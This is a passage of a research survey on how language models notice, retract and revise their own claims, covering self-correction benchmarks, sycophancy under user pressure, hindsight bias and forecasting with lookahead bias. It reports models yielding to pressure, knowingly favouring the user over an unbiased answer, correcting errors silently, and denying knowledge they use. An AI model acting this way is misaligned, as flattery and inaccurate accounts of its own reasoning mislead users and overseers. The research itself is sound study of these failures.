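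Recall rose much more than the model's judgment improved. For Llama, recall more than tripled, while d' rose moderately, from 1.26 to 1.73. Much of the rise in recall came from making the model judge its answer every time, when before it had usually stopped after giving the name.

### Is the signal a belief?

Two accounts fit the Clinton case. In Yang and Jia's, the model briefly holds a false belief, representing Clinton as a correct answer while it writes. In the other, the model produces a likely name without ever retrieving the birthplace, and the probe would detect only that nothing has marked the answer as wrong. Which account is right also affects whether a model's false statement could count as a lie.

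A probe trained on true and false statements may detect something that usually accompanies truth rather than truth itself. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which applies such probes to models playing characters, warns that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A famous New York politician is a very plausible answer to a question about New York politicians. The entropy result is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but plausibility can differ from the model's certainty about each token.

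The direction could also represent a readiness to contradict. When Yang and Jia steered too hard, Llama followed its answers with "nor" and Olmo with "Nope". The rejection of right answers fits this interpretation, but it also fits Yang and Jia's, because a model made to treat every answer as false would retract the right ones too.

The "is" experiment favours the explanation that the model has not retrieved the birthplace. Adding the word, which carries no information about Clinton, more than doubled recall on the birthplace questions without any steering. This seems to have let the model write down a fact it already had. But recall on the parent questions stayed at about 14 per cent, so continuing the sentence is not always enough.

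Yang and Jia also trained a different probe on Llama's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it was 82 per cent accurate. The activations therefore contain usable information about correctness that the model mostly does not act on. When they used this probe to decide which way to steer each answer, the model retracted 74 per cent of its wrong answers with 81 per cent precision. But some of the right answers came from the answer key, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise names the model would not have produced itself.

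To help separate the two accounts, an experimenter could give a fresh copy of the model the transcript up to and including "Hillary Clinton" and ask where Clinton was born. If the copy said "New York" much more often than the model does in a separate conversation, the answer already in the transcript would have distorted what it could retrieve. If the copy said "Chicago", that would be weaker evidence for the other account, because the question itself might prompt the model to retrieve a fact it had not been using. The experimenter could therefore also train a probe for the birthplace and check whether Chicago was already present in the activations at the name.

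Writing an answer can affect how a model assesses it later. Kumaran and colleagues found that when their model could see its earlier answer, it held on to that answer and became more confident in it. They ruled out simple copying as the explanation, as well as a general preference for information in the context over knowledge in the weights. The model could have gained confidence from seeing the answer without having been confident in it while writing.

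### Errors in the user's text and in the model's own

A model that knows enough to correct a mistake may still leave it uncorrected in its own turn. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own turn, as a prefill. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but ended its reply without correcting it when it was in the model's own turn.

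Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On such trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7 per cent of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7 per cent when it was in the model's own. This relative drop, its blind spot, is 57 per cent (1 − 0.427/0.997). Across 14 open models without a reasoning mode, and three sets of questions up to multi-step mathematics, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent.

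The model can naturally stop once its own turn contains an answer, but a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn contains the error from the effect of starting a new turn. The blind spot may therefore have little to do with the model treating the error as its own.

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89 per cent on average. "But" and "However" also helped. Like Yang and Jia's "is", these words supply no facts, but they are much stronger hints that something is wrong. Every test item contained an error, so the results do not show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

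Tsui traces the problem to training data. In several common collections of example conversations, the typical reply contains no correction words. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections cut its blind spot by 76 per cent. Two of the three tests were mathematical, though almost none of the training examples were.

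Tsui also found a direction in the activations that separates errors in the user's message from errors in the model's turn. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 per cent on school maths when the error was in the user's message, but 2 per cent when it was in the model's own turn. Steering the activations towards the user's side raised the lower score to 26 per cent, while steering by the same amount in a random direction left it at 2. "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in another way.

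Other models wrote many of these errors, so Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as text from a user. The models corrected only 4 to 11 per cent. They may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the rest. Yang and Jia ask separate questions to rule out that possibility.

### Models that reason before answering

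Reasoning models have a chance to catch a mistake before the user sees an answer. The ones Tsui tested had a small blind spot, and some did slightly better on errors in their own turn. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open reasoning models at five points in their reasoning. They inserted text such as a wrong step, an invented fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia, then let the model resume. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems. Phrases of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" helped them recover. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these phrases and lowered accuracy, though the content stayed the same.

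All the models had solved these problems before the interruption, so they could reach the answer. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) found that a model was less likely to recover and answer correctly when it started from a longer stretch of mistaken reasoning. Training on such failed openings made accuracy fall more slowly as they got longer, but models also benefited slightly less from correct openings, a drawback similar to a loss of precision.

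Reasoning models seldom overturn their own answers unprompted. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight of them on competition and school mathematics, marking each point where a model reached an answer and comparing that answer with the next. More than 90 per cent of the passages between consecutive answers confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Checking after the first answer used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The 2 per cent is a share of all such passages, including those that followed a right answer, so it cannot be compared with Yang and Jia's recall.

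Researchers also disagree on how often models change course, largely because they count different things. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts changes in the line of reasoning and finds that they are rare and usually followed by lower accuracy, though changes that the researchers triggered helped. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) counts backtracking and, by one of its measures, finds it in more than 90 per cent of reasoning traces on competition problems. Correct traces tended to backtrack earlier, at around 2,000 words compared with 3,000 on one set, while wrong traces kept backtracking until late. A model that often writes "wait" may therefore be struggling with a problem rather than finding its mistakes.

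Some models correct an error without acknowledging it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, put arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the working of four models. In three models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, the working carried the error through to a wrong conclusion, but the final answer was right in 55 to 78 per cent of school maths problems. These three corrected the error openly in fewer than 6 per cent. Qwen3 4B corrected it openly in 43 per cent, and in 82 per cent of a harder set.

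When models silently corrected themselves, giving a right answer after a wrong calculation without retracting the error, they might have solved the problem again from the question and ignored their working. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with a reference to the earlier thinking. Some silent corrections remained in both tests, and a count of retractions would miss them.

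The models did much worse on natural errors than on inserted ones. The published figures imply that when the models' own working reached a wrong conclusion, the final answer was right in at most 11 per cent of cases. These were problems the models found difficult, whereas the inserted mistakes were simple slips in problems they could usually solve. The models may therefore have lacked the knowledge they needed, or a mistake may be harder to notice when it follows from the model's own reasoning. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check separately that the model could recognise each faulty step, as Yang and Jia did for each wrong name.

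## Taking back claims after new facts are revealed

The archive caption may affect more than one claim. Suppose the model had made four claims about the library: that it opened in 1962, that it marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2012, that it was already open when the railway closed in 1964, and that it stands on the high street. The caption gives 1958 as the opening year, which contradicts the first claim and undermines the one about the anniversary. It supports the claim about the railway and has no bearing on the address. The model should withdraw the opening date and the anniversary and keep the other two claims.

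To test this, a researcher has a model write passages that each contain several claims. For each passage, the researcher prepares new facts and decides in advance which claims they undermine, support or leave untouched. The model reads these facts, then lists the claims it would withdraw. No published study appears to have run this full design, but several have run parts of it.

### Scoring the withdrawals

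Take 100 claims, of which the reveals undermine 40.

| Effect of the reveal | Claims | Withdrawn | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undermines the claim | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Supports the claim | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Leaves it untouched | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The hit rate is the share of undermined claims that the model withdraws, here 30/40, or 0.75. The false-alarm rate is the share of the other claims that it withdraws, here 12/60, or 0.20. This gives d' = z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84, or about 1.5.

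Signal detection theory also has a measure of the model's general lean, called the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give it as

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here, a positive c means that the model is reluctant to withdraw claims. The model in the table has a c of 0.08, so it has almost no bias. Another model might withdraw only 18 of the 40 undermined claims and 3 of the other 60. Its d' is also about 1.5, but its c is 0.89. The two models have similar accuracy, with the right decision on 78 and 75 of the 100 claims, even though the first withdraws twice as many claims as the second. Dong and colleagues give a real example from a test of when to use a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely used the tool and Phi used it most of the time.

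Separate false-alarm rates for supported and untouched claims are useful because the two kinds of false alarm can have different causes. In the table, the rates are 10 per cent for supported claims and 25 per cent for untouched ones. A model that withdraws many untouched claims may be withdrawing everything near the mistake, while one that withdraws supported claims has probably misread the evidence.

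### Deciding which claims should go

A claim can lose its basis without being false, so a researcher needs more than a list of contradictions. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents that work together, uses a travel plan as an example. A later conversation about trains does not affect the itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination.

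*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that sorts claims in this way. A language model interprets each remark in a conversation, and an ordinary program records which claims rest on which others. When a premise no longer holds, the program follows the links and flags every claim that depended on it. In one test conversation, a team chooses an editing system based on three assumptions. If one of them fails, the program has to flag that choice but not the team's decision about access control.

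He and colleagues also tested five models on long lists of facts, in which later entries replaced more than a third of the earlier ones. On simple questions about the current facts, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.95 without the system and from 0.94 to 0.98 with it. But the program does the sorting, so these results don't show which claims a model would withdraw by itself.

Tests of belief revision measure the model's own judgment. *Belief Revision* (2024) scores how often a model changes a conclusion when a new premise requires it and how often it keeps one when no change is required, then averages the two. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes a small edit to the premises of a logic problem and asks for the conclusion again. On 30 problems, Qwen3 1.7B was right 67 per cent of the time before the edit and 47 per cent after it. It kept its original answer in 60 per cent of the cases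 where the answer should have changed. However, these tests ask for a single conclusion and don't ask the model to select which claims in a longer passage to take back.

The undermined claims should also be no more obscure than the others. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that retractions cluster around ambiguous, weakly grounded or context-dependent claims. If the undermined claims were mostly of this kind, a model could score well by withdrawing the claims it was least sure of, without using the revealed facts.

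### Worthless and false reveals

A model might withdraw claims whenever any new document appears. To detect this, the researcher includes some reveals that contain no relevant information. Kumaran and colleagues did something similar in their experiment with city latitudes (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). In some trials, they told the model that a fictitious adviser was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing between two options. When this adviser disagreed and Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, the model still switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence had been above about 0.77.

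Advice from a better adviser is real evidence, and Bayes' rule says how far it should move the model. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows when the advice opposed an answer it could not see, but only 1.1 times as far when the advice agreed. In this example, a shift 2.58 times too large would take the model's confidence to 0.37, and it would switch.

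A false reveal is harder to score because withdrawing a true claim is reasonable if a reliable source gives the wrong date and the model can't check it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, therefore judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, even if the new answer is wrong. In the reveal design, withdrawing a true claim should count as a false alarm only if a fresh copy of the model can tell that the reveal is false.

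Shapira and colleagues attributed the same suggested answers to different sources. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of suggestions attributed to the user and 98 per cent of those attributed to a credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Opus 5 therefore looks much better at resisting users, but it also resists credible sources. Half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct, so the rates measure how often each model adopts a suggestion, not how well it tells correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Instructing models to resist the user's suggestions also made them less likely to follow reliable sources.

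### Pressure without new information

A user who offers no facts can still push a model to withdraw a claim. Giving in too readily is called sycophancy, and it can look the same as learning from evidence. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two by adding evidence, pressure, both or neither to the same scenario. Someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a manager, applies the pressure by asking for a particular conclusion.

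They score movement towards that conclusion from −1 to 1. When Qwen3 8B had to oppose a statement, support it or say it was uncertain, evidence moved it by 0.35 and pressure by 0.12. When it had to recommend an action, evidence moved it by −0.04 and pressure by 0.18, so pressure had the larger effect. The results also depended on the control. In a separate comparison where Qwen chose between opposing and supporting, pressure moved it by 0.08 relative to a neutral message from the same person. When the control message also encouraged the model to weigh the evidence, the effect was −0.13.

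*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a simpler control. It replays a conversation with and without the user's pushback and keeps everything else the same. Across about 760,000 replays with eleven models, the effect depended heavily on the kind of pressure. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 5 when the user mildly disputed its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 22 when the user mildly disputed its answer.

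Huang and Zhang also asked models to trace two counters through a short program, a task with a definite right answer. When the user stated the opposite opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. When the user mildly disputed the answer, the gap was 65 points. Sonnet corrected itself largely by working the problem out again. Numerical working appeared in 15 per cent of its replies without pressure and in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges. Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion. When its reply to that opinion showed no working, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time.

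A model can pick the right claims to withdraw even when a challenge contains no new facts, because the challenge prompts it to recompute its answer. Researchers who want to measure the effect of revealing new facts should therefore compare the model's response with its response to an equally forceful challenge that reveals none.

How often models give up true claims also depends on what they know. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examines 103,939 replies from eight models and finds that they gave up firmly established facts only 1.3 per cent of the time. On hard problems, most concessions came from models that could not reliably solve them. Some models that appear to be deferring may therefore have had little reason to trust their answers.

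### The same claims from someone else

If a model withdraws the same claims when the transcript attributes them to another writer, its choice does not depend on the model having written them. Existing experiments show that attribution makes a difference, but it can do so for reasons unrelated to memory.

In the latitude experiment, Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 85 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 39 per cent when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues then used a sentence in the prompt to tell the model that the original answer came from another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma now changed the answer 31 per cent of the time when it was hidden and 33 per cent when it was visible, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. Gemma's resistance therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt presents the answer as its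 own.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether a model is more likely to reject a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, when the step is attributed to another source. They placed the step in the model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the same step just before this request, labelled as a user message, tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama 3.3 70B explicitly rejected none of 30 wrong steps in mathematics problems when they appeared only in its own reasoning, and 87 per cent when they also appeared as memory entries. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate rose from 53 to 93 per cent.

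Part of this increase may come from repeating the step next to the request, because the version with only the model's own reasoning did not repeat it. In a further test on Qwen2.5 72B, setting the copy apart from the surrounding text without naming its author produced some of the increase, and adding the author label produced more. A fair version of the reveal experiment would list the claims in the same place and format each time and change only the stated author.

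### "That was wrong" and "I did not know that then"

Even if a model did well with all these controls, that would not show that it remembered what it hadn't known. To withdraw the right claims about the library, it has to re-read its claims consistently, compare each one with the caption and work out the consequences, such as the date of the fiftieth anniversary. None of these steps depends on what the model knew when it wrote the passage, so a librarian with the transcript and the caption could do the same.

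*Honest but Wrong* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal account of retraction that separates honesty from truth. In its example, a legal assistant tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. The statement was false, but whether the assistant was honest depends on what it believed when it spoke, so an honest mistake never becomes a lie later.

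In their model, the assistant can retract a claim it made if it no longer believes the claim and thinks the client would find it credible. The conditions don't include what the assistant believed when it made the claim, so an assistant that lied about the deadline could retract its claim in the same words as one that was mistaken.

The same applies to the library. Once the caption has established the date, the model is correct to say "that was wrong", whatever it knew earlier, but if it says "I did not know that then", that may be false.

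| When the model wrote "1962" | "That was wrong" | "I did not know that then" |
|---|---|---|
| It had no access to the date 1958 | Correct | Correct |
| It could have produced 1958, but the random draw gave 1962 | Correct | Incorrect |

A model might still use some trace of its earlier state, for example by more readily dropping claims it was unsure of while writing. But a model that only recomputed would probably drop many of the same claims.

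Huang and Zhang found direct evidence that the visible text affects these decisions. They wrote answers to the counter problems and presented them to Sonnet 4.6 as its own. Pressure made Sonnet abandon a correct answer 17 to 32 points more often when the transcript contained only the result, but 4 to 6 points more often when it also contained the full working. Sonnet had not done that working, so the protection came from reading it. The effect was unclear on new problems.

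### What remains after a model gives in

A model can also say "that was wrong" about a true claim it knew. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) creates such cases and then tests whether the model can still produce the right answer. The study starts with 1,500 factual questions and keeps those that a model answers correctly in two different wordings. A user then pushes one false answer in up to four messages. The first contradicts the model, the second asserts the false answer confidently, the third insists on it, and the fourth appeals to authority.

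As soon as the model accepts the false answer, Dutta and colleagues save the conversation. They then continue it in several separate ways, so that no test affects another. In one test, they ask the model for the fact again in the same conversation, and in another, they ask in a new one.

| Model | Known answers | Gave in | Right afterwards, same conversation | Right afterwards, new conversation |
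|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 67 | 92.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |

Llama and DeepSeek gave in to pressure about equally often, but DeepSeek then returned to the right answer every time. Llama hardly ever did, even though it could still answer most of the questions in a new conversation. These are small models, and the pressure was strong. Twelve other pressure messages were on average 13 to 29 points less effective than the researchers' standard one, depending on the model.

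The final question was also worded differently in the same conversation and the new one, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison that used the same final question throughout. It covered 46 cases in which Llama had given in. Llama answered 16 correctly with the full history, 32 when the history contained only its original correct exchange, and 42 when it contained the question and a neutral acknowledgement. An earlier run had produced only 7 correct answers with the full history, so the exact figure is unstable. The comparable differences for Qwen and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. Six larger models did not benefit from a new conversation either. Across 87 cases, they answered 79 correctly in the old conversation and 75 in a new one.

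In Dutta and colleagues' study, Llama could produce the right answer in two wordings before the pressure, but usually could not afterwards in the same conversation. If Llama judged its earlier knowledge by recomputing the answer, it could wrongly report that it had never known it. The study did not ask the models what they had known.

Clearing the history also removes useful corrections. When a model changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked it again in two new conversations and let it answer only if both agreed. In 200 cases of pressure, this rule reduced lasting false answers from 2 to none. But in 200 cases where the user had supplied a genuine correction, it reduced right answers from 163 to none.

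Telling the model to start afresh does not work reliably either. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) put models under pressure, told them to reset, and measured how far their answers still were from those they gave in a clean conversation. In five combinations of model and question set where the effect was large, the average gap was 0.46. Deleting the most forceful message reduced it to 0.41, and deleting the two most forceful reduced it to 0.28. The gap came close to zero only when Shnaidman removed all the pressure.

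## Setting aside what was learned later

Once the user has pasted in the archive caption, a model can compare the two dates and tell that 1962 was wrong. Saying what it would have answered without the caption is harder, because the model has to leave the new date out of its reasoning while that date is still in its context. People find this hard too, and psychologists have studied their mistakes for about fifty years.

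### People who know how things turned out

The classic experiments appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003). Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. The other four groups each also read a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three groups received false information.

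Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students who believed a false report of a Gurka victory gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those not told the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the events and groups, and the reported outcome seemed more likely in every one, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

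Some increase in the estimates may be reasonable, since a result is evidence of how likely it was. Fischhoff therefore gave the same material to other students and asked them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly better than the estimates of students who weren't given this instruction.

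These students had never made an estimate without knowing the result, so they had to imagine one. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth also tested people's memory of real estimates. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. If they thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had, and if they thought it had not happened, they remembered giving it a lower one.

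FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 paper and two failures. The successful one, a 2021 study with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people try to disregard an outcome they already know.

Young children make a more extreme version of the mistake. A 3-year-old who opens a crayon box and finds candles will typically claim to have known all along that it held candles. By age 5, children say they first expected crayons. Sobel, Li and Corriveau (2007) also describe an experiment in which preschoolers learned a new fact or heard one they already knew. In both cases, the children readily said they had always known it.

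### Repeating guesses after learning a rule

Adults can misremember their own decisions within minutes. In *I would not have done that* (Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, 2026), 300 people searched a grid for hidden black squares. Half of them then played on symmetrical grids and learned to use the symmetry. Afterwards, all the players saw where the squares in the first round had been and earned a bonus for repeating their first-round guesses, including the mistakes. If knowing about the symmetry had distorted memory, the players who learned it should have recalled fewer first-round mistakes than the others. The two groups recalled similar numbers, 8.3 and 8.9, but both had made almost 14 about two minutes earlier.

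In a second game, learning a rule did affect how players later repeated their choices. On each of 60 turns, 100 players chose one of three boxes, only one of which contained gems. For each player, the box in one position, such as the left, never contained any. Players gradually learned to avoid that position. When they then had to repeat their choices, they avoided it from the first few turns, as if they had known the rule from the start. They chose it about equally often overall, on 25 per cent of turns in the game and 24 per cent in the repeat, so the evidence is mainly in when they chose it.

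In a third experiment, the researchers told players the rule and marked where the gems had been, then asked them to repeat their choices. This time, the repeated choices showed a learning curve much like the original one. Sawa and colleagues suggest that people recall a choice partly by making it again, and that showing them the right answer stops them from relying on this method. But the rule still had some influence. When players misremembered a successful choice, they picked the position that never had gems 38 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

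Choosing again is the human counterpart of recomputing, and it fails once the person has learned something relevant.

### The hindsight shift

When the answers are numbers, the size of the bias can be written as

hindsight shift = (recalled estimate − original estimate) / (true value − original estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a library opened with 400 books, learns that it had 1,000, and later recalls having guessed 520. The shift is (520 − 400) / (1,000 − 400) = 0.2, so the recalled guess has moved a fifth of the way towards the truth. Perfect recall gives 0, and someone who believes they guessed 1,000 scores 1. A negative shift means the recalled guess has moved away from the truth.

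The measure is undefined if the original guess was right and unstable if it was close. Someone who guessed 990 and recalls 1,010 has a shift of 2, although their memory is off by only 20 books. Ordinary forgetting also changes the numbers people recall, so a control group should recall its guesses without learning the truth. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, treating a shift towards the true value as a sign of hindsight bias.

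The test is trivial for a language model if its first answer is still in the transcript. The model can just reread its earlier message and repeat "400", which gives a shift of exactly 0.

One remedy is to hide the first answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Another is to collect estimates from many fresh copies of the model that have not seen the true figure, then show the figure to other copies and ask what they would have estimated without it.

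Both remedies test imagination instead of memory, as does Fischhoff's instruction to answer as if the result were unknown. With no trace of the first answer left, a shift near 0 would show only that the model can predict what it would say without the new fact. To look for a trace, an experimenter could leave the answer visible and ask about something it does not reveal, such as how wide a range of figures had seemed plausible to the model when it answered. The fresh copies' estimates would show the actual range.

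### Asking a model to ignore what it knows

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can work out what it would have decided without certain information. They call this counterfactual self-simulation. They compared the answers of two models, the small open model Qwen2.5 7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with those of blinded copies that had never seen the information.

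The first task had 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, and "yes" always favoured the person. Christian and Mazor wrote each case in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races. They also wrote a blinded version that used "they" and mentioned neither gender nor race. They measured each answer as the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

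The models then received instructions not to discriminate, to ignore race and gender, or to say what they would have decided without knowing either. In another condition, the conversation also contained a version without race or gender, presented as the model's own rewrite, and the user asked the model to imagine it had seen only that version.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B, average distance from blinded answer | GPT-4.1, average distance from blinded answer |
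|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the rewritten version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of the blinded copy. The gap was largest when the model was asked directly for the decision it would have made without the information. Qwen's odds then differed from the blinded odds by a factor of more than 200 on average.

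The instructions reduced some of the differences between groups, and with the rewritten version neither race nor gender had a significant effect. But a model can treat all groups alike and still give answers its blinded copy would not. When asked to decide as if they didn't know, the models were much more likely to say "yes", especially in cases where the blinded copy would have said "no". In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 normally favoured male applicants slightly, but with this instruction it disfavoured them. The instructions also changed the wording of the question, which may explain part of the difference between the models' answers and those of their blinded copies.

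The second task used 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about washing up. The model read both sides' accounts, with one labelled as the user's, and chose a side. Each account appeared both as the user's and as the other person's, and in both orders. Labelling an account as the user's raised support for it by 16.1 units in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1.

Qwen still showed an effect of more than 11 units when told to ignore who the user was or to answer as if it didn't know. The same instructions reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 but did not remove it. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and favoured the other person by 5.9 units.

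### Consulting a blinded copy

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models seldom used it without a reason. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent. When asked what they would have decided without knowing them, Qwen used it in 8 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 35 per cent.

The models did not always blind the copy properly. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 18 to 33 per cent of its prompts, depending on the instruction. Qwen left them in 65 and 78 per cent. Sometimes a model left out the question itself, as if the copy could see the conversation. In the disputes, the models rarely used the tool, and the prompts they wrote often lacked necessary information.

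To test how the models would use a good answer from the copy, the researchers wrote the blinded prompts themselves and put the copy's replies into the conversation. In the decisions about people, both models nearly always followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blinded answers than under any other condition, and no group had a significant advantage.

The copy helped less in the disputes. Some bias towards the user remained, although far less than with instructions alone. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83 per cent of the time when the copy's answer favoured the user and 76 per cent when it did not. For Qwen, the rates were 94 and 89 per cent. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they had an unbiased answer and overrode it. However, the models might have combined the copy's answer with their own, which already leaned towards the user,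 and this would produce the same pattern without any intention to please.

The models gave one-word answers in these tests, with no room to reason, and newer models may do better. The results still suggest caution about the library case. If a user asks, "What would you have said without the caption?", a fresh copy of the model that has not seen the caption is a better source than the model that has. A model that consults such a copy can report the answer correctly without being able to simulate or remember its earlier state.

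### Forecasting events that are already in the weights

A blinded copy works only if the unwanted information is in the context, where a researcher can delete it. If the model learned the information in training, every copy has it. Researchers who test forecasting on past events call this problem lookahead bias, because a model may appear to predict an outcome it learned in training.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on an earlier date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. They adapted their answers about 82 per cent of the time when the later fact was the answer itself, such as who was president, and 70 per cent of the time when a word had gained a new meaning. The rate fell to 19 per cent when the later fact affected the answer only indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if its knowledge ended in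 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 had not yet happened.

The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 adapted its answers to at least 70 per cent of these indirect questions, compared with at most 15 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. But Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that merely asking a model to think step by step can make its answers worse. On a selection of the same questions, GPT-4o gave the right answer for the earlier date 51 per cent of the time with a plain instruction, 25 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, and 66 per cent when it first restated the cutoff and recalled a relevant fact with its date. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up events from after the cutoff.

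A model that gives the right answer for 2018 may still be influenced by what it learned later. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, therefore measured forecast accuracy. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some of the questions had resolved before the models' training data ended, and others afterwards. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both kinds.

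Each forecast's Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of question. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, so the later questions were only slightly harder.

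A comparison of two models supports the same conclusion. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the problem. Reasoning models mentioned information from after the cutoff in only about 1 per cent of cases, yet their gap was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for the other models. A model's account of what it would have predicted can therefore show no sign of later knowledge even when the outcome influences its forecast.

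Even the date when a model's knowledge ends can be uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onwards. But when its instructions gave November 2023 as its cutoff, it described a meeting between Biden and Xi on 15 November that the governments had announced only a week earlier. A model's denial that it knows something therefore doesn't establish that it lacks the knowledge.

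### Detecting a remembered outcome

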